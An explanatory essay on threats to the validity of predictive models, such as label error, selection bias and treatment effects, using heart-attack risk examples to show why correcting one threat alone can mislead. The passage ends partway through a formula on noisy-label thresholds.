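# Correcting one threat to model validity at a time, and why it can create false confidence

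## What is model validity, and what threatens it?

A predictive model is software that estimates an unknown outcome from recorded facts. Developers fit it to past cases that have a recorded outcome, called the label. Hospitals use such models to decide who gets extra care, and child-welfare agencies use them to decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Model validity is how well a model predicts what its users need it to predict, in the setting where they use it. Several problems can reduce validity at once. The labels may be wrong, the training data may be a skewed sample, and past decisions may have changed the outcomes the model learns from.

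### A model that predicts heart attacks

A hospital might run a care programme that gives high-risk patients closer supervision and more resources. Places are limited, so a model helps staff choose whom to enrol by predicting who will have a heart attack. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use one imaginary patient to show how much can go wrong in a single record. Staff did not enrol this patient, who then had a heart attack that no doctor diagnosed. If staff had enrolled the patient, the programme would have prevented the heart attack, but a doctor would have diagnosed one by mistake.

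| Decision | What happens to the patient | What the medical record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled (the actual decision) | Heart attack | No heart attack |
| Enrolled (the alternative) | No heart attack | Heart attack |

Only the upper right-hand entry appears in the data, so the model is trained on a patient who had a heart attack as an example of someone who did not. A developer who could obtain both right-hand entries would do no better, because together they suggest that the programme causes a heart attack, when for this patient it prevents one.

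The target outcome is what decision-makers want to predict. This hospital wants to find people who need the programme, so its target is whether a patient would have a heart attack without it. The proxy label is the recorded outcome that stands in for the target, here a diagnosis in the medical record. (A US care-programme algorithm that researchers audited in 2019 used the cost of care as its proxy label for medical need.)

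### Errors in the label

Label error is a mismatch between the proxy label and the target outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, two rates describe it. The rate α is the share of true negatives that the record lists as positive: patients who had no attack but carry a diagnosis. The rate β is the share of true positives that the record lists as negative: patients whose attack nobody diagnosed. If a patient's true probability of an attack is *p*, the probability that the record will show one is

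(1 − β) × *p* + α × (1 − *p*).

With β at 0.4 and α at 0.01, a patient whose true risk is 10% has a recorded risk of 6.9%. More data will not move that figure towards 10%, because every additional record is subject to the same two rates. The formula assumes that the rates are the same for all patients who received the same decision. Guerdan and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it can be unreasonable in practice.

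β is far from zero for heart attacks. *Sex and ethnic differences in unrecognized myocardial infarctions*, a study of a multi-ethnic population, estimates that 20–60% of attacks go undiagnosed in the acute phase. According to *Electrocardiographic criteria for silent myocardial infarction*, silent or unrecognised attacks make up between a third and nearly half of those seen in various cohort studies. Some of these patients have no symptoms, some do not think their symptoms are serious enough to seek help, and others see a doctor who misses the diagnosis.

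Electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, can also give false positives. Abnormal "Q waves" on the trace suggest an old heart attack, but people who have never had one can have them too. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a joint document of European and American heart societies, therefore advises doctors to confirm the finding by imaging where they can. So estimates of β based on electrocardiograms have their own errors and depend on the criteria researchers chose for reading the trace.

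Label bias is label error whose rate differs between groups of people. *Sex and ethnic differences in unrecognized myocardial infarctions* summarises literature showing that, among people who have had a heart attack, the share with an unrecognised attack is greater in women than in men, so the false-negative rate, β, is higher for women. Suppose, with invented figures, that β is 0.5 for women and 0.3 for men and that there are no false positives. If a woman and a man both have a true risk of 10%, the data will show 5% for her and 7% for him, and a hospital using those figures to allocate its last place would give it to the man.

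### Past decisions, skewed samples and shortcuts

A treatment effect is the change that a decision causes in an outcome. The care programme prevents some attacks, so the patients it protected have no attack on record. A model that ignores enrolment will therefore rate similar new patients as low-risk and keep them out of the programme that would help them. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the same failure in child welfare, where a model trained on observed outcomes screens out families who would benefit from services. The decision can also change the label error, because enrolled patients see doctors more often, which probably lowers β among them and may raise α. Guerdan and colleagues therefore give both rates a separate value for each decision.

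Training the model only on patients who stayed out of the programme addresses the treatment effect but introduces selection bias, which arises when the training data are not a representative sample of the people on whom the model will be used. Doctors did not choose at random which patients to enrol. If they enrolled the frailest, the remaining patients are fitter than the people the model will assess, and the model has few frail patients to learn from. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the enrolled patients outside the programme. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "selective labels" for outcomes that the data contain only when certain decisions are made.

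How serious this is depends on whether the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. If they do, a developer can give more weight to the few frail patients who stayed out, so that the sample resembles the whole population. But a doctor may have noticed breathlessness and never written it down. If breathlessness influenced both the decision and the outcome, it causes what statisticians call unmeasured confounding, and reweighting on the recorded facts cannot fully remove the distortion.

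Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on. The doctors' selection produces one, as does moving the model to a hospital with older patients. Coston and colleagues point out that nearly every predictive model is also subject to shift over time, because it learns from past data to predict the future. Labels can shift too. The universal definition of a heart attack reached its fifth version in 2026, and such a revision can change who receives the diagnosis.

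The last threat is the shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Imagine that one clinic gives every patient an electrocardiogram and so records more heart attacks than nearby clinics. The model may come to treat the clinic's code as a sign of risk, even though the patients there are no more prone to heart disease than patients elsewhere. A famous earlier example from psychology is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues from the people around it about when to start and stop.

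However, a useful predictor does not have to be a direct cause. Coston and colleagues give the example of race and death from COVID-19, where access to health care is one plausible link. They object to features that have no plausible causal path to the target.

Researchers have methods for dealing with many of these faults. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, lists earlier approaches in a table, and none of them addresses more than two of the sources of bias the paper discusses. Critics of single corrections object to this practice of addressing so few sources at once.

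### Where the idea of validity comes from

Social scientists developed most of this vocabulary for experiments and psychological tests. In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished an experiment's internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in that specific instance) from its external validity (which other populations and settings the effect extends to). He and Thomas Cook later added a type for the statistics, and construct validity, which concerns whether a researcher's measurements represent the construct the researcher talks about. A construct is a general idea, often one that nobody can observe directly, like intelligence or medical need.

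Shadish and colleagues define validity as "the approximate truth of an inference". On this view, validity is a property of conclusions, never of methods, and even a randomised experiment does not guarantee it. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, similarly applies validity to the meaning of a test's scores and the actions people base on them, rather than to the test itself. So the heart-attack model is neither valid nor invalid. "This patient has a 7% chance of receiving a diagnosis" may be a sound reading of its output while "this patient has a 7% chance of a heart attack" is not.

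Coston and colleagues apply the idea of validity to predictive models. They call a measure, test or model valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. A predictive algorithm must therefore predict what its users believe it predicts. Likewise, they consider an audit valid when it evaluates what the auditor wants to evaluate. They also require acceptable accuracy both inside and outside the training environment.

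The three main types of validity sort the threats fairly well:

- Construct validity asks whether a diagnosis is a good measure of a heart attack. Messick names two ways for a measure to fail here, and the diagnosis suffers from both. It is too narrow, since it leaves out silent attacks, and it picks up something extraneous, namely how often a patient sees a doctor.
- Internal validity asks whether a claim holds for the cases studied. If enrolled patients had fewer attacks, was that the programme's doing? For a predictive model, Coston and colleagues turn this into the question of whether a defensible causal relationship connects the features to the target, and the clinic code has none.
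- External validity asks whether the result carries over to other people, places and times. Selection bias and distribution shift belong mainly here.

The term "threat to validity" also comes from this tradition and means a specific reason why an inference may be partly or completely wrong. Shadish and colleagues advise researchers to ask how a threat would apply to the case, whether it is plausible and not just possible, and whether it works in the same direction as the observed result. For example, suppose that enrolled patients had fewer attacks and the hospital credits the programme. If doctors tended to enrol fitter patients, that selection could explain the whole difference. If they enrolled the frailest, selection cannot explain it, and the programme's benefit is probably larger than the raw difference.

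### Why held-out accuracy hides shared faults

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are records they set aside before training. They compare the model's predictions with the labels in those records. This is a good way to catch a model that has memorised its training cases, but it does little to expose the threats above, because the held-out labels come from the same doctors, clinics and decisions as the training labels.

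Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients outside the programme have a heart attack, and 60 of those 100 are diagnosed. For simplicity, there are no false positives, and the 40 missed patients share a feature that appears in their records, such as no reported chest pain. One model reproduces the diagnoses exactly, so it scores 100% on the held-out test but misses 40 attacks. Another model flags all 100 patients who have an attack. Its 40 extra correct predictions count as errors on the test, so it scores 96%, and a developer who relies on the test will choose the worse model.

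Missed attacks do less damage when doctors miss them at random. No model can reproduce a random pattern, and the formula for recorded risk still ranks patients correctly as long as α + β < 1. But the predicted risks are still too low, and comparing them with the held-out labels doesn't reveal this, because those labels miss attacks too.

Testing on held-out data can miss the other threats in much the same way. If the held-out patients are also people whom doctors kept out of the programme, they are just as unrepresentative as the training sample. Coston and colleagues describe training and evaluating a model on the same selectively labelled data as common but potentially invalid. A model that uses the clinic code as a shortcut still predicts well as long as the held-out records come from the same clinics, and a shift that occurs next year is not in this year's data.

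In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues split the developer's work into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer chooses a variable in the data to stand in for the target outcome. In the prediction step, the developer trains a model to predict that variable. Developers can use held-out data to check the prediction step but not the measurement step, because the target outcome is not in the data. Strong test results are therefore not enough to show that a model's predictions of the target are valid.

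Comparing one measure with another can expose a fault only if they don't share it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) warn that comparing measures with the same fault can create a "false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a tool US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. It uses new arrests to measure new crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of other arrest-based tools, but that agreement would provide no evidence about crimes that led to no arrest.

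### Reliability and fairness

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results. To contrast reliability with validity, Jacobs and Wallach borrow the questions "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. They mention a statistical model of teaching quality that gave a New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is a failure of reliability whatever the teacher's true quality. Two cardiologists are reliable if they apply the same criterion to the same electrocardiogram and always agree, but both will miss a heart attack that left no trace on it. Coston and colleagues therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

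*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Averaging reduces random error, so the average of many readings from an unbiased ruler gets closer to a person's true height. It doesn't remove systematic error, such as the exaggeration in the heights people report on dating sites, where both sexes exaggerate and men do so more. The distinction is somewhat less clear for yes-or-no labels. Even if doctors miss attacks purely by chance, every miss lowers the recorded risk, so the misses don't cancel out.

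Fairness concerns how a model treats different people, and there are several conflicting accounts of what it requires. Coston and colleagues place it under "value alignment", meaning compliance with the values of the people a system affects, and keep that separate from validity. Messick counts the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, but treats harm from a faulty measure as a measurement problem and harm that follows from an accurate one as a problem of social policy. For example, a perfectly valid heart-attack model could still be used in an unfair rule for allocating places.

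Coston and colleagues call validity a prerequisite for fairness because it is hard to judge whether a model serves people's values without knowing what it predicts. The usual fairness checks compare error rates between groups, using the labels to compute them. At the invented rates of missed diagnoses used earlier, 0.5 for women and 0.3 for men, doctors would diagnose 50 of 100 women with heart attacks and 70 of 100 men. If the model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in each group and none of the undiagnosed ones, a check against the records shows the same miss rate for both. But the model has flagged only 40 of the women and 56 of the men, so it has missed 60 heart attacks in women and 44 in men.

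## What does the critique claim, and where does it come from?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that people discuss how to make AI systems fair or transparent before checking that the systems work. Guerdan and colleagues drew on this broader criticism a year later when they warned against correcting one threat to validity and leaving the rest.

### The assumption that AI systems work

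The fallacy in the title is to assume that AI systems already in use do what their makers claim. Vendors have an obvious motive for assuming this, but Raji and colleagues find the same assumption among academics, policymakers and critics of AI. For example, someone who fears that facial recognition will let a city track everybody assumes that it can recognise faces. In a pilot by New York's transit authority, the reported error rate was 100%, but the programme went ahead. Raji and colleagues want people to ask first whether a product works, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks.

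To find out how systems fail, they used the AIAAIC repository, a spreadsheet of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies to which journalists contribute. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and in which the technology's own failure had led to the reported harm. They sorted the cases by cause, revising the categories as they went, and arrived at four classes of failure. The table shows some of their examples.

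| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No data could support the prediction, or the necessary data will never exist | Software meant to infer "criminality" from a face |
| Engineering failures | Developers choose a poor design, carry it out badly or omit a safeguard | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose developers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
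| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its developers did not plan for | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers or researchers overstate or misdescribe what the system can do | A start-up's "AI" bookkeeping that accountants mostly did by hand |

Some of these failures involve several threats to validity at once. Raji and colleagues class many predictive policing tools as practically impossible because accurate data on when and where crimes occur do not exist. Recorded crime depends on which victims go to the police and on where officers patrol, and some records date from periods of unlawful policing. A developer who adjusted for unreported crime would still have the other two problems.

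The 283 cases show that AI systems can fail in many ways, but they cannot show how often systems fail. The repository collects incidents and controversies, so it leaves out systems that worked without incident, and its cases end in 2021. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers annotated all 874 incidents in a different collection, the AI Incident Database, but that collection doesn't count successful systems either. The evidence therefore supports the opening sentence of Raji and colleagues' abstract, "Deployed AI systems often do not work", better as a warning than as an estimate of how often systems fail.

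Raji and colleagues come closest to the later critique in their remarks on fairness. Much fairness research tries to balance fairness against accuracy, which assumes that the model would be the best available, or at least useful, without any fairness constraint. That is true only under certain conditions, including that the labels measure what they should. They give the example of a method that removes disparities between groups from a model's output but preserves the order in which it ranks people, so if the original order is wrong, the new one is too. They make a similar complaint about audits of hiring tools, which mostly compare selection rates between groups and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product.

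Work on explaining models also often assumes that the model works. For example, telling a rejected loan applicant how to improve their chances next time is only useful if it does. Raji and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as engineers who use explanations to find bugs. They also credit the US Food and Drug Administration with not taking performance for granted in its guidance on medical software.

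### What Guerdan and colleagues added

The critique comes from Guerdan and colleagues. Discussing their results, they write that dealing with one threat on its own does not settle doubts about a model's validity, and that it "risks promoting false confidence". They build on Raji and colleagues, who object to asking about fairness, or some other value, before asking whether the system works. Guerdan and colleagues cite that work for the validity concerns but cite nobody for the claim about false confidence, which Raji and colleagues do not make.

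They present both points as findings of their experiments. The experiments compared the predictions of models with different corrections, which can show whether a corrected model was accurate. But the experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether anyone trusted a corrected model too much.

The critique combines claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that a single correction is insufficient because other threats remain. To establish this for a particular model, a critic only has to show that a second threat is present and large enough to matter.

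A bolder claim is that the threats interact. Each can change the size of another, so a correction for one threat can get even that threat wrong. Suppose that doctors miss 40% of heart attacks among patients outside the care programme and 10% among those in it, and that there are no false positives. A developer who ignores enrolment estimates one miss rate for everybody, say 30%, and corrects for it by dividing every recorded risk by 0.7. If two patients each have a true risk of 10%, the uncorrected data show 6% for the one outside the programme and 9% for the one in it. The correction raises the unenrolled patient's figure to 8.6%, which is closer to the truth, but raises the enrolled patient's to 12.9%, which is further from it. The developer tried to correct only the label error and got it wrong because the enrolment decision affects how large that error is. To test for interaction, researchers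 have to vary the threats separately and together and compare the results.

The claim that a correction creates false confidence is about how much people trust a model. Some extra trust after a correction may be justified, since the model may be better. A study would have to show that the correction raised trust by more than the improvement warranted. Showing excessive trust alone is not enough. For example, Raji and colleagues describe how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams in the UK and classed 97% of the tests as invalid or questionable. The Home Office seemed falsely confident when it began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the quality of this evidence, but no correction had caused that confidence.

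Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A model is valid for a decision only if no serious threat to its validity remains.
2. Models that inform important decisions usually face several serious threats.
3. A single correction removes one of them at most.
4. So a successful single correction does not make such a model valid.
5. People tend to take a successful correction as evidence that the whole model is sound.
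6. So single corrections risk giving people false confidence.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. Step 2 could be false of a particular model, but the heart-attack and policing examples show how easily threats accumulate. The argument doesn't require the threats to interact, though interaction would make the problem in step 3 worse, because a correction may not even remove the threat it targets. Step 5 is the crucial step, because a developer who corrects the labels and knows that selection bias remains has no false confidence, however poor the model is.

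### Perfect labels for the wrong target

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, gives a philosophical argument that correcting one threat at a time is not enough. The paper starts from a well-known case of the 1990s, in which Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. The network was fairly accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the patient who died as the greater risk about 86% of the time. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was probably because doctors treated asthmatics more aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care.

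The doctors wanted to know who would be in most danger if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded who died under the care patients actually received. Tal calls this kind of mismatch, between the target decision-makers have in mind and what the labels record, target specification bias. It can persist even if every label is correct, and there is no reason to think anyone had miscounted the deaths in this case.

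Tal distinguishes it from two more familiar faults. A clerk may enter a test result wrongly, or the test may miss the disease. Better records and better tests can fix these faults, but the improved labels still describe the actual world. A doctor choosing a treatment is usually asking about a hypothetical one. More data from the same hospital would not reveal the problem either, because its doctors would go on treating asthmatics differently.

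Correcting the labels may even strengthen a misleading pattern. In an invented example, 5% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients die, and the hospital fails to record a fifth of the deaths in each group. The recorded death rates are then 4% and 8%. Restoring the missing deaths widens the gap from four percentage points to five, making asthma look more protective. Tal warns that a good fit to corrected labels can be a sign of inaccuracy.

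The pneumonia case also involves a treatment effect, so Tal's category overlaps with a threat statisticians already knew, but it is broader because it also covers diagnosis. US doctors typically diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients than in white patients, so a dataset of accurate biopsies may contain too few early cancers in Black patients. Tal doesn't measure how common the problem is, but cases like these show that a serious error can remain even when the labels are accurate.

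### Fixes that fail outside the model

Other leftover problems lie in the institutions that use a model. Computer scientists often practise abstraction: they treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five traps that await people who try to make models fair in this way:

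- In the framing trap, designers model the software but not the people who act on its output.
- In the portability trap, they move a solution to a social setting it does not suit.
- In the formalism trap, they reduce fairness to a formula. The law may forbid firing someone for one reason and allow it for another, and a formula that looks only at outcomes cannot tell the two apart.
- In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
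- In the solutionism trap, as UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* summarises it, they fail to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology.

The framing trap can undo a correction even if the mathematics behind it is faultless. Suppose the developer of a tool for bail decisions guarantees that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below a given figure. Judges receive the scores as recommendations and do not follow them consistently. If a judge follows only some of them, the true disparity may exceed the guaranteed limit, and if she overrides the tool more readily for some kinds of case than for others, the guarantee may be worthless. Selbst and colleagues say they are not criticising individual contributions to the field, most of which they consider excellent on their own terms.

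Coston and colleagues suggest that a fix can do harm as well as fall short. If developers chose the wrong thing to predict or measured it badly, aligning the model with human values afterwards may be difficult or impossible, and they write that attempts "may actually backfire". They don't explain the mechanism at that point. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, offer one from political philosophy. A policy that closes a visible gap between the real world and an ideal one can make matters worse if it ignores what caused the gap. For instance, a perfectly just society might pay no attention to race, but adopting race-blind rules today would block efforts to remedy past discrimination. Because this argument is about justice, it supports the interaction claim only by analogy.

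Warnings about false confidence also recur in the literature. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), people working on policy reform often use fairness methods to determine whether an algorithm is "fair" and therefore appropriate for making decisions. This inference from one good property to trust in the whole model is step 5 of the argument.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) closely restates the critique. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical technique that combines a model's predictions for many cases with a smaller set of labelled cases, used to correct the predictions' bias. The correction works only if the labelled cases are representative enough. If they include few members of some group, the analyst may have no way to tell that the predictions for that group are wrong. Some of the technique's assumptions also can't be tested. The paper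 describes "a risk of false confidence" when analysts run the checks they can, get reassuring results and conclude that all the assumptions hold. Like Guerdan and colleagues' warning, this is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will behave.

### The objection that all progress is piecemeal

One objection to the critique of single corrections is that no list of threats is ever complete, so every correction leaves something uncorrected, and a standard that no model can meet doesn't help anyone choose between models. Guerdan and colleagues' own method corrects for label error, treatment effects and selection bias together, but it still assumes that error rates are uniform within each decision and that the records include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. If a partial correction creates false confidence, a method that corrects for three threats could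 create more of it than a method that corrects for one.

The objection has a respectable basis in philosophy. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Amartya Sen, who contrasts troubleshooting particular injustices with seeking "the simultaneous fulfilment of the entire cluster of perfectly just societal arrangements". By the same reasoning, a hospital that knows its doctors miss heart attacks in women could reasonably correct for that before it has a complete account of what is wrong with its data. But Fazelpour and Lipton, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, add that troubleshooters need a causal explanation of the problem before they decide what to do about it.

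The critics accept much of this. Raji and colleagues compare a model that handles every unusual case to software without bugs, and consider both impossible. They are concerned with systems that lack basic functions. Coston and colleagues likewise say that perfect alignment between data and purpose is generally unattainable, and that the central question is how large the misalignment is.

Tal uses atomic clocks as an example of how to account for imperfection. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influence, and no laboratory can produce one. Physicists therefore estimate how far each clock departs from the ideal and include the uncertainty of that estimate when they evaluate the clock's accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to likewise report accuracy against the target that doctors care about and include a margin of uncertainty for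 what is unknown.

So the critique is compatible with piecemeal fixes, but it limits what people may conclude after making one. A hospital that has corrected for missed diagnoses may say that its model allows for them at the assumed rate, but not that the model predicts heart attacks in the patients it will assess, because the hospital has not addressed how doctors chose whom to enrol.

Some recent work limits its conclusions in this way. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes, such as a student's grades, better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Coston considers a failure inconclusive, but also a reason for developers to re-examine how they framed the problem. A pass is evidence about only one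 aspect of validity, and Coston recommends using other methods alongside the test.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, found no sign that arbitrary modelling choices systematically determined what happened to individual applicants. The paper treats this reassuring result as evidence against one specific harm and leaves open a broader critique by Wang and colleagues. They argue that predictive systems in consequential settings share a set of flaws, including mismatched targets and distribution shift, that are hard to fix by technical means.

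*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) describes any justification for a decision aid as "unavoidably provisional" and requires the aid's provider to seek as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. This lets developers proceed without a complete list of threats to validity, but it doesn't specify when they can stop looking.

Limiting the conclusions answers the parts of the objection about insufficiency and false confidence, but not the part about interaction. If correcting one threat can push predictions further from the truth, as it did for the enrolled patient, a developer may have good reason to wait until they have dealt with the other threat too. Whether they should wait depends on the sizes and directions of the errors.

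## When does correcting one error help, and when does it make a model worse?

If two errors push an estimate in opposite directions, they partly cancel out. Correcting only one can then leave the estimate further from the truth.

### Two errors that cancel

In an invented example, a hospital wants to estimate how many heart attacks to expect among the people it serves so that it can plan the size of its care programme. Half have a true risk of 10% and half have a true risk of 30%, so the true average is 20%. The hospital's data have two faults. High-risk people see doctors more often, so they make up 75% of the sample. Doctors also miss 20% of the heart attacks in each group, though they never diagnose one by mistake (β = 0.2 and α = 0).

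The missed diagnoses lower the recorded risk from 10% to 8% in the low-risk group and from 30% to 24% in the high-risk group. An analyst can correct the labels by dividing each recorded risk by 0.8, and correct the sample by weighting each group at one half, its share of the population.

| Correction | Calculation | Estimated average risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 24% | 20% |
| Labels only | 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% | 25% |
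| Sample only | 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 24% | 16% |
| Both | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% | 20% |

The uncorrected estimate is right by accident. The skewed sample raises the average risk from 20% to 25%, and missing a fifth of the heart attacks brings it back down to 20%. In a population of 10,000, the hospital should expect 2,000 heart attacks. It would expect 2,500 if it corrected only the labels, and 1,600 if it corrected only the sample. Both corrections are done properly, but neither gives the hospital what it wanted, which is the true average risk in the whole population. Correcting only the labels gives the true average risk of the people in the sample (25%), and correcting only the sample gives the share of the whole population that doctors would diagnose (16%).

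Correcting only the labels makes the hospital's forecast worse, but it can still fix predictions for individual patients. With uncorrected labels, a model that can tell the two groups apart predicts 8% and 24%. Correcting the labels changes these figures to 10% and 30%, which are exactly right, because the mix of groups in the sample doesn't affect a prediction made for each group separately.

Real health records often have both selection bias and misclassified outcomes, which *Prevalence estimation by joint use of big data and health survey* names as the two main reasons such records give biased estimates of how common a condition is. Its example is NYC Macroscope, which monitors public health in New York using patients' electronic records. The system covers too few young men and too many people from poor neighbourhoods, yet its estimates for diabetes, high blood pressure and smoking were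 comparable to those from surveys. This is reassuring, but the estimates could match either because both errors are small or because two large errors cancel.

### A rule for two errors

Suppose that an estimate is off by b₁ + b₂, where b₁ is the error a developer can remove and b₂ is the error that will remain. The size of the total error, ignoring its sign, is |b₁ + b₂| before the correction and |b₂| after it. Removing b₁ therefore makes the estimate worse exactly when

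|b₂| > |b₁ + b₂|.

Squaring both sides and cancelling b₂² gives b₁² + 2b₁b₂ < 0. This holds only if b₁ and b₂ have opposite signs and |b₁| < 2|b₂|. If the signs are the same, the two errors add up, and removing either one always helps. The table shows what happens when the remaining error is −4 percentage points.

| Error removed (b₁) | Total error before | Total error after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
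| −3 | −7 | −4 | Better |
| +2 | −2 | −4 | Worse |
| +6 | +2 | −4 | Worse |
| +10 | +6 | −4 | Better |

Fixing the largest error first can make a model worse, as the third row shows. The errors of +6 and −4 add up to +2, so removing the +6 leaves −4 and doubles the size of the total error. Removing the −4 instead is even worse, because it leaves +6. When two errors have opposite signs, removing the smaller one always increases the total error, and removing the larger one reduces it only if the larger is more than twice the size of the smaller.

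A developer may not know the sign of either error. If both were independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, removing one would make the estimate worse about 35% of the time but would reduce the average size of the total error by 29%. Real errors may not behave like this, but the calculation suggests that the possibility of harm alone is a weak reason to leave a known error uncorrected. Evidence that the other error has the opposite sign is a much better reason.

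The rule treats the errors as additive, but the hospital's are not quite additive. Missed diagnoses lower the estimate by a fifth, which is 5 points in the skewed sample but only 4 points in a representative one. To apply the rule, a developer has to know how large the remaining error will be after the correction. Factorial tests can show this by measuring the errors separately and together.

### Corrections that enlarge the remaining error

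Some corrections greatly change the error that remains, and these can make a model worse even when the errors have the same sign. In *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, Steiner and Kim (2016) analysed the case where two background factors influence both the treatment people receive and their outcomes, but the analyst has data on only one of them.

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how much close supervision reduces heart attacks. Staff more closely supervise frail patients and patients with a family history of heart disease. Both groups have more heart attacks regardless of supervision, so supervision looks less effective than it is. The hospital records frailty but not family history. An analyst can remove the bias due to frailty by comparing equally frail patients. But among those patients, family history explains more of the remaining differences in supervision, so the bias it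 causes grows.

In Steiner and Kim's linear model, the two factors are unrelated to each other, and adjusting for the recorded one multiplies the remaining bias by 1/(1 − r²). Here r is the strength of the link between the recorded factor and the treatment, where 1 means that the factor fully determines the treatment. When r is 0.9, the multiplier is about 5.3. Suppose frailty, the recorded factor, contributes 8 points of bias and family history contributes 2, for a total of 10. Adjusting for frailty removes the 8 points but increases the other 2 to about 10.5, so the total bias is slightly larger than before.

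With a link as strong as 0.9, the recorded factor almost completely determines how much treatment each person gets. With r at 0.1, family history would have to cause about 100 times as much bias as frailty before adjusting for frailty did any harm. So when errors have the same sign, correcting what one can is usually safe unless the recorded factor very strongly influences the treatment.

Opposite signs make things worse. When r is close to zero, Steiner and Kim find, as with additive errors, that adjusting does harm if the unrecorded factor causes more than half as much bias as the recorded one. The threshold drops to 43% at r = 0.5 and to about 9% at r = 0.95.

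They also show that adjusting for a poor measurement of the recorded factor can leave less overall bias than adjusting for a good one. Suppose the recorded factor causes a bias of +6, the unrecorded factor causes a bias of −2, and r is small enough to ignore the amplification. Adjusting for a perfect measurement removes the whole +6 and leaves −2. Adjusting for a measurement that is only two-thirds reliable removes +4, and the remaining +2 cancels the −2. Nobody could plan for this cancellation without knowing the size of the unrecorded bias. These results are about estimating the effect of a treatment, so they apply most directly to models that must account for how a decision affects patients.

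### Label errors that need no correction

With label error, a developer can sometimes work out that no correction is necessary. Collecting the terms in the earlier formula for recorded risk gives the label-error equation in its simplest form:

recorded risk = α + (1 − α − β) × true risk.

Solving it for the true risk gives the correction:

true risk = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β).

For the patient with a recorded risk of 6.9%, setting α to 0.01 and β to 0.4 gives a true risk of 0.059 / 0.59, or 10%. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of both rates. Estimates of the share of heart attacks missed range from 20% to 60%, and over that range the same recorded risk could mean a true risk from 7.5% to 15.1%.

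The equation also shows which uses of a model are safe without correction. If α and β are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, the equation describes an upward-sloping straight line, so label error doesn't change how people are ranked. A hospital that wants to enrol the 100 people at highest risk can then use the uncorrected risks.

In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved a matching result for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the usual measure of ranking. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The model with the highest AUC on the faulty labels also has the highest AUC on the true outcomes, but the AUC measured on the faulty labels is wrong. If 10% of patients have a heart attack, α is 0.05 and β is 0.4, their formula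 implies that a true AUC of 0.80 would appear as 0.66. A developer could therefore use the faulty labels to choose between two models, but not to report how good the chosen one is.

Many decisions depend on a threshold instead of a ranking. Suppose that a doctor wants to treat everyone whose risk is above 50%. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, a threshold of 50% on the recorded risk corresponds to a threshold on the true risk of

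(0.5 − α) / (1 − α − β).

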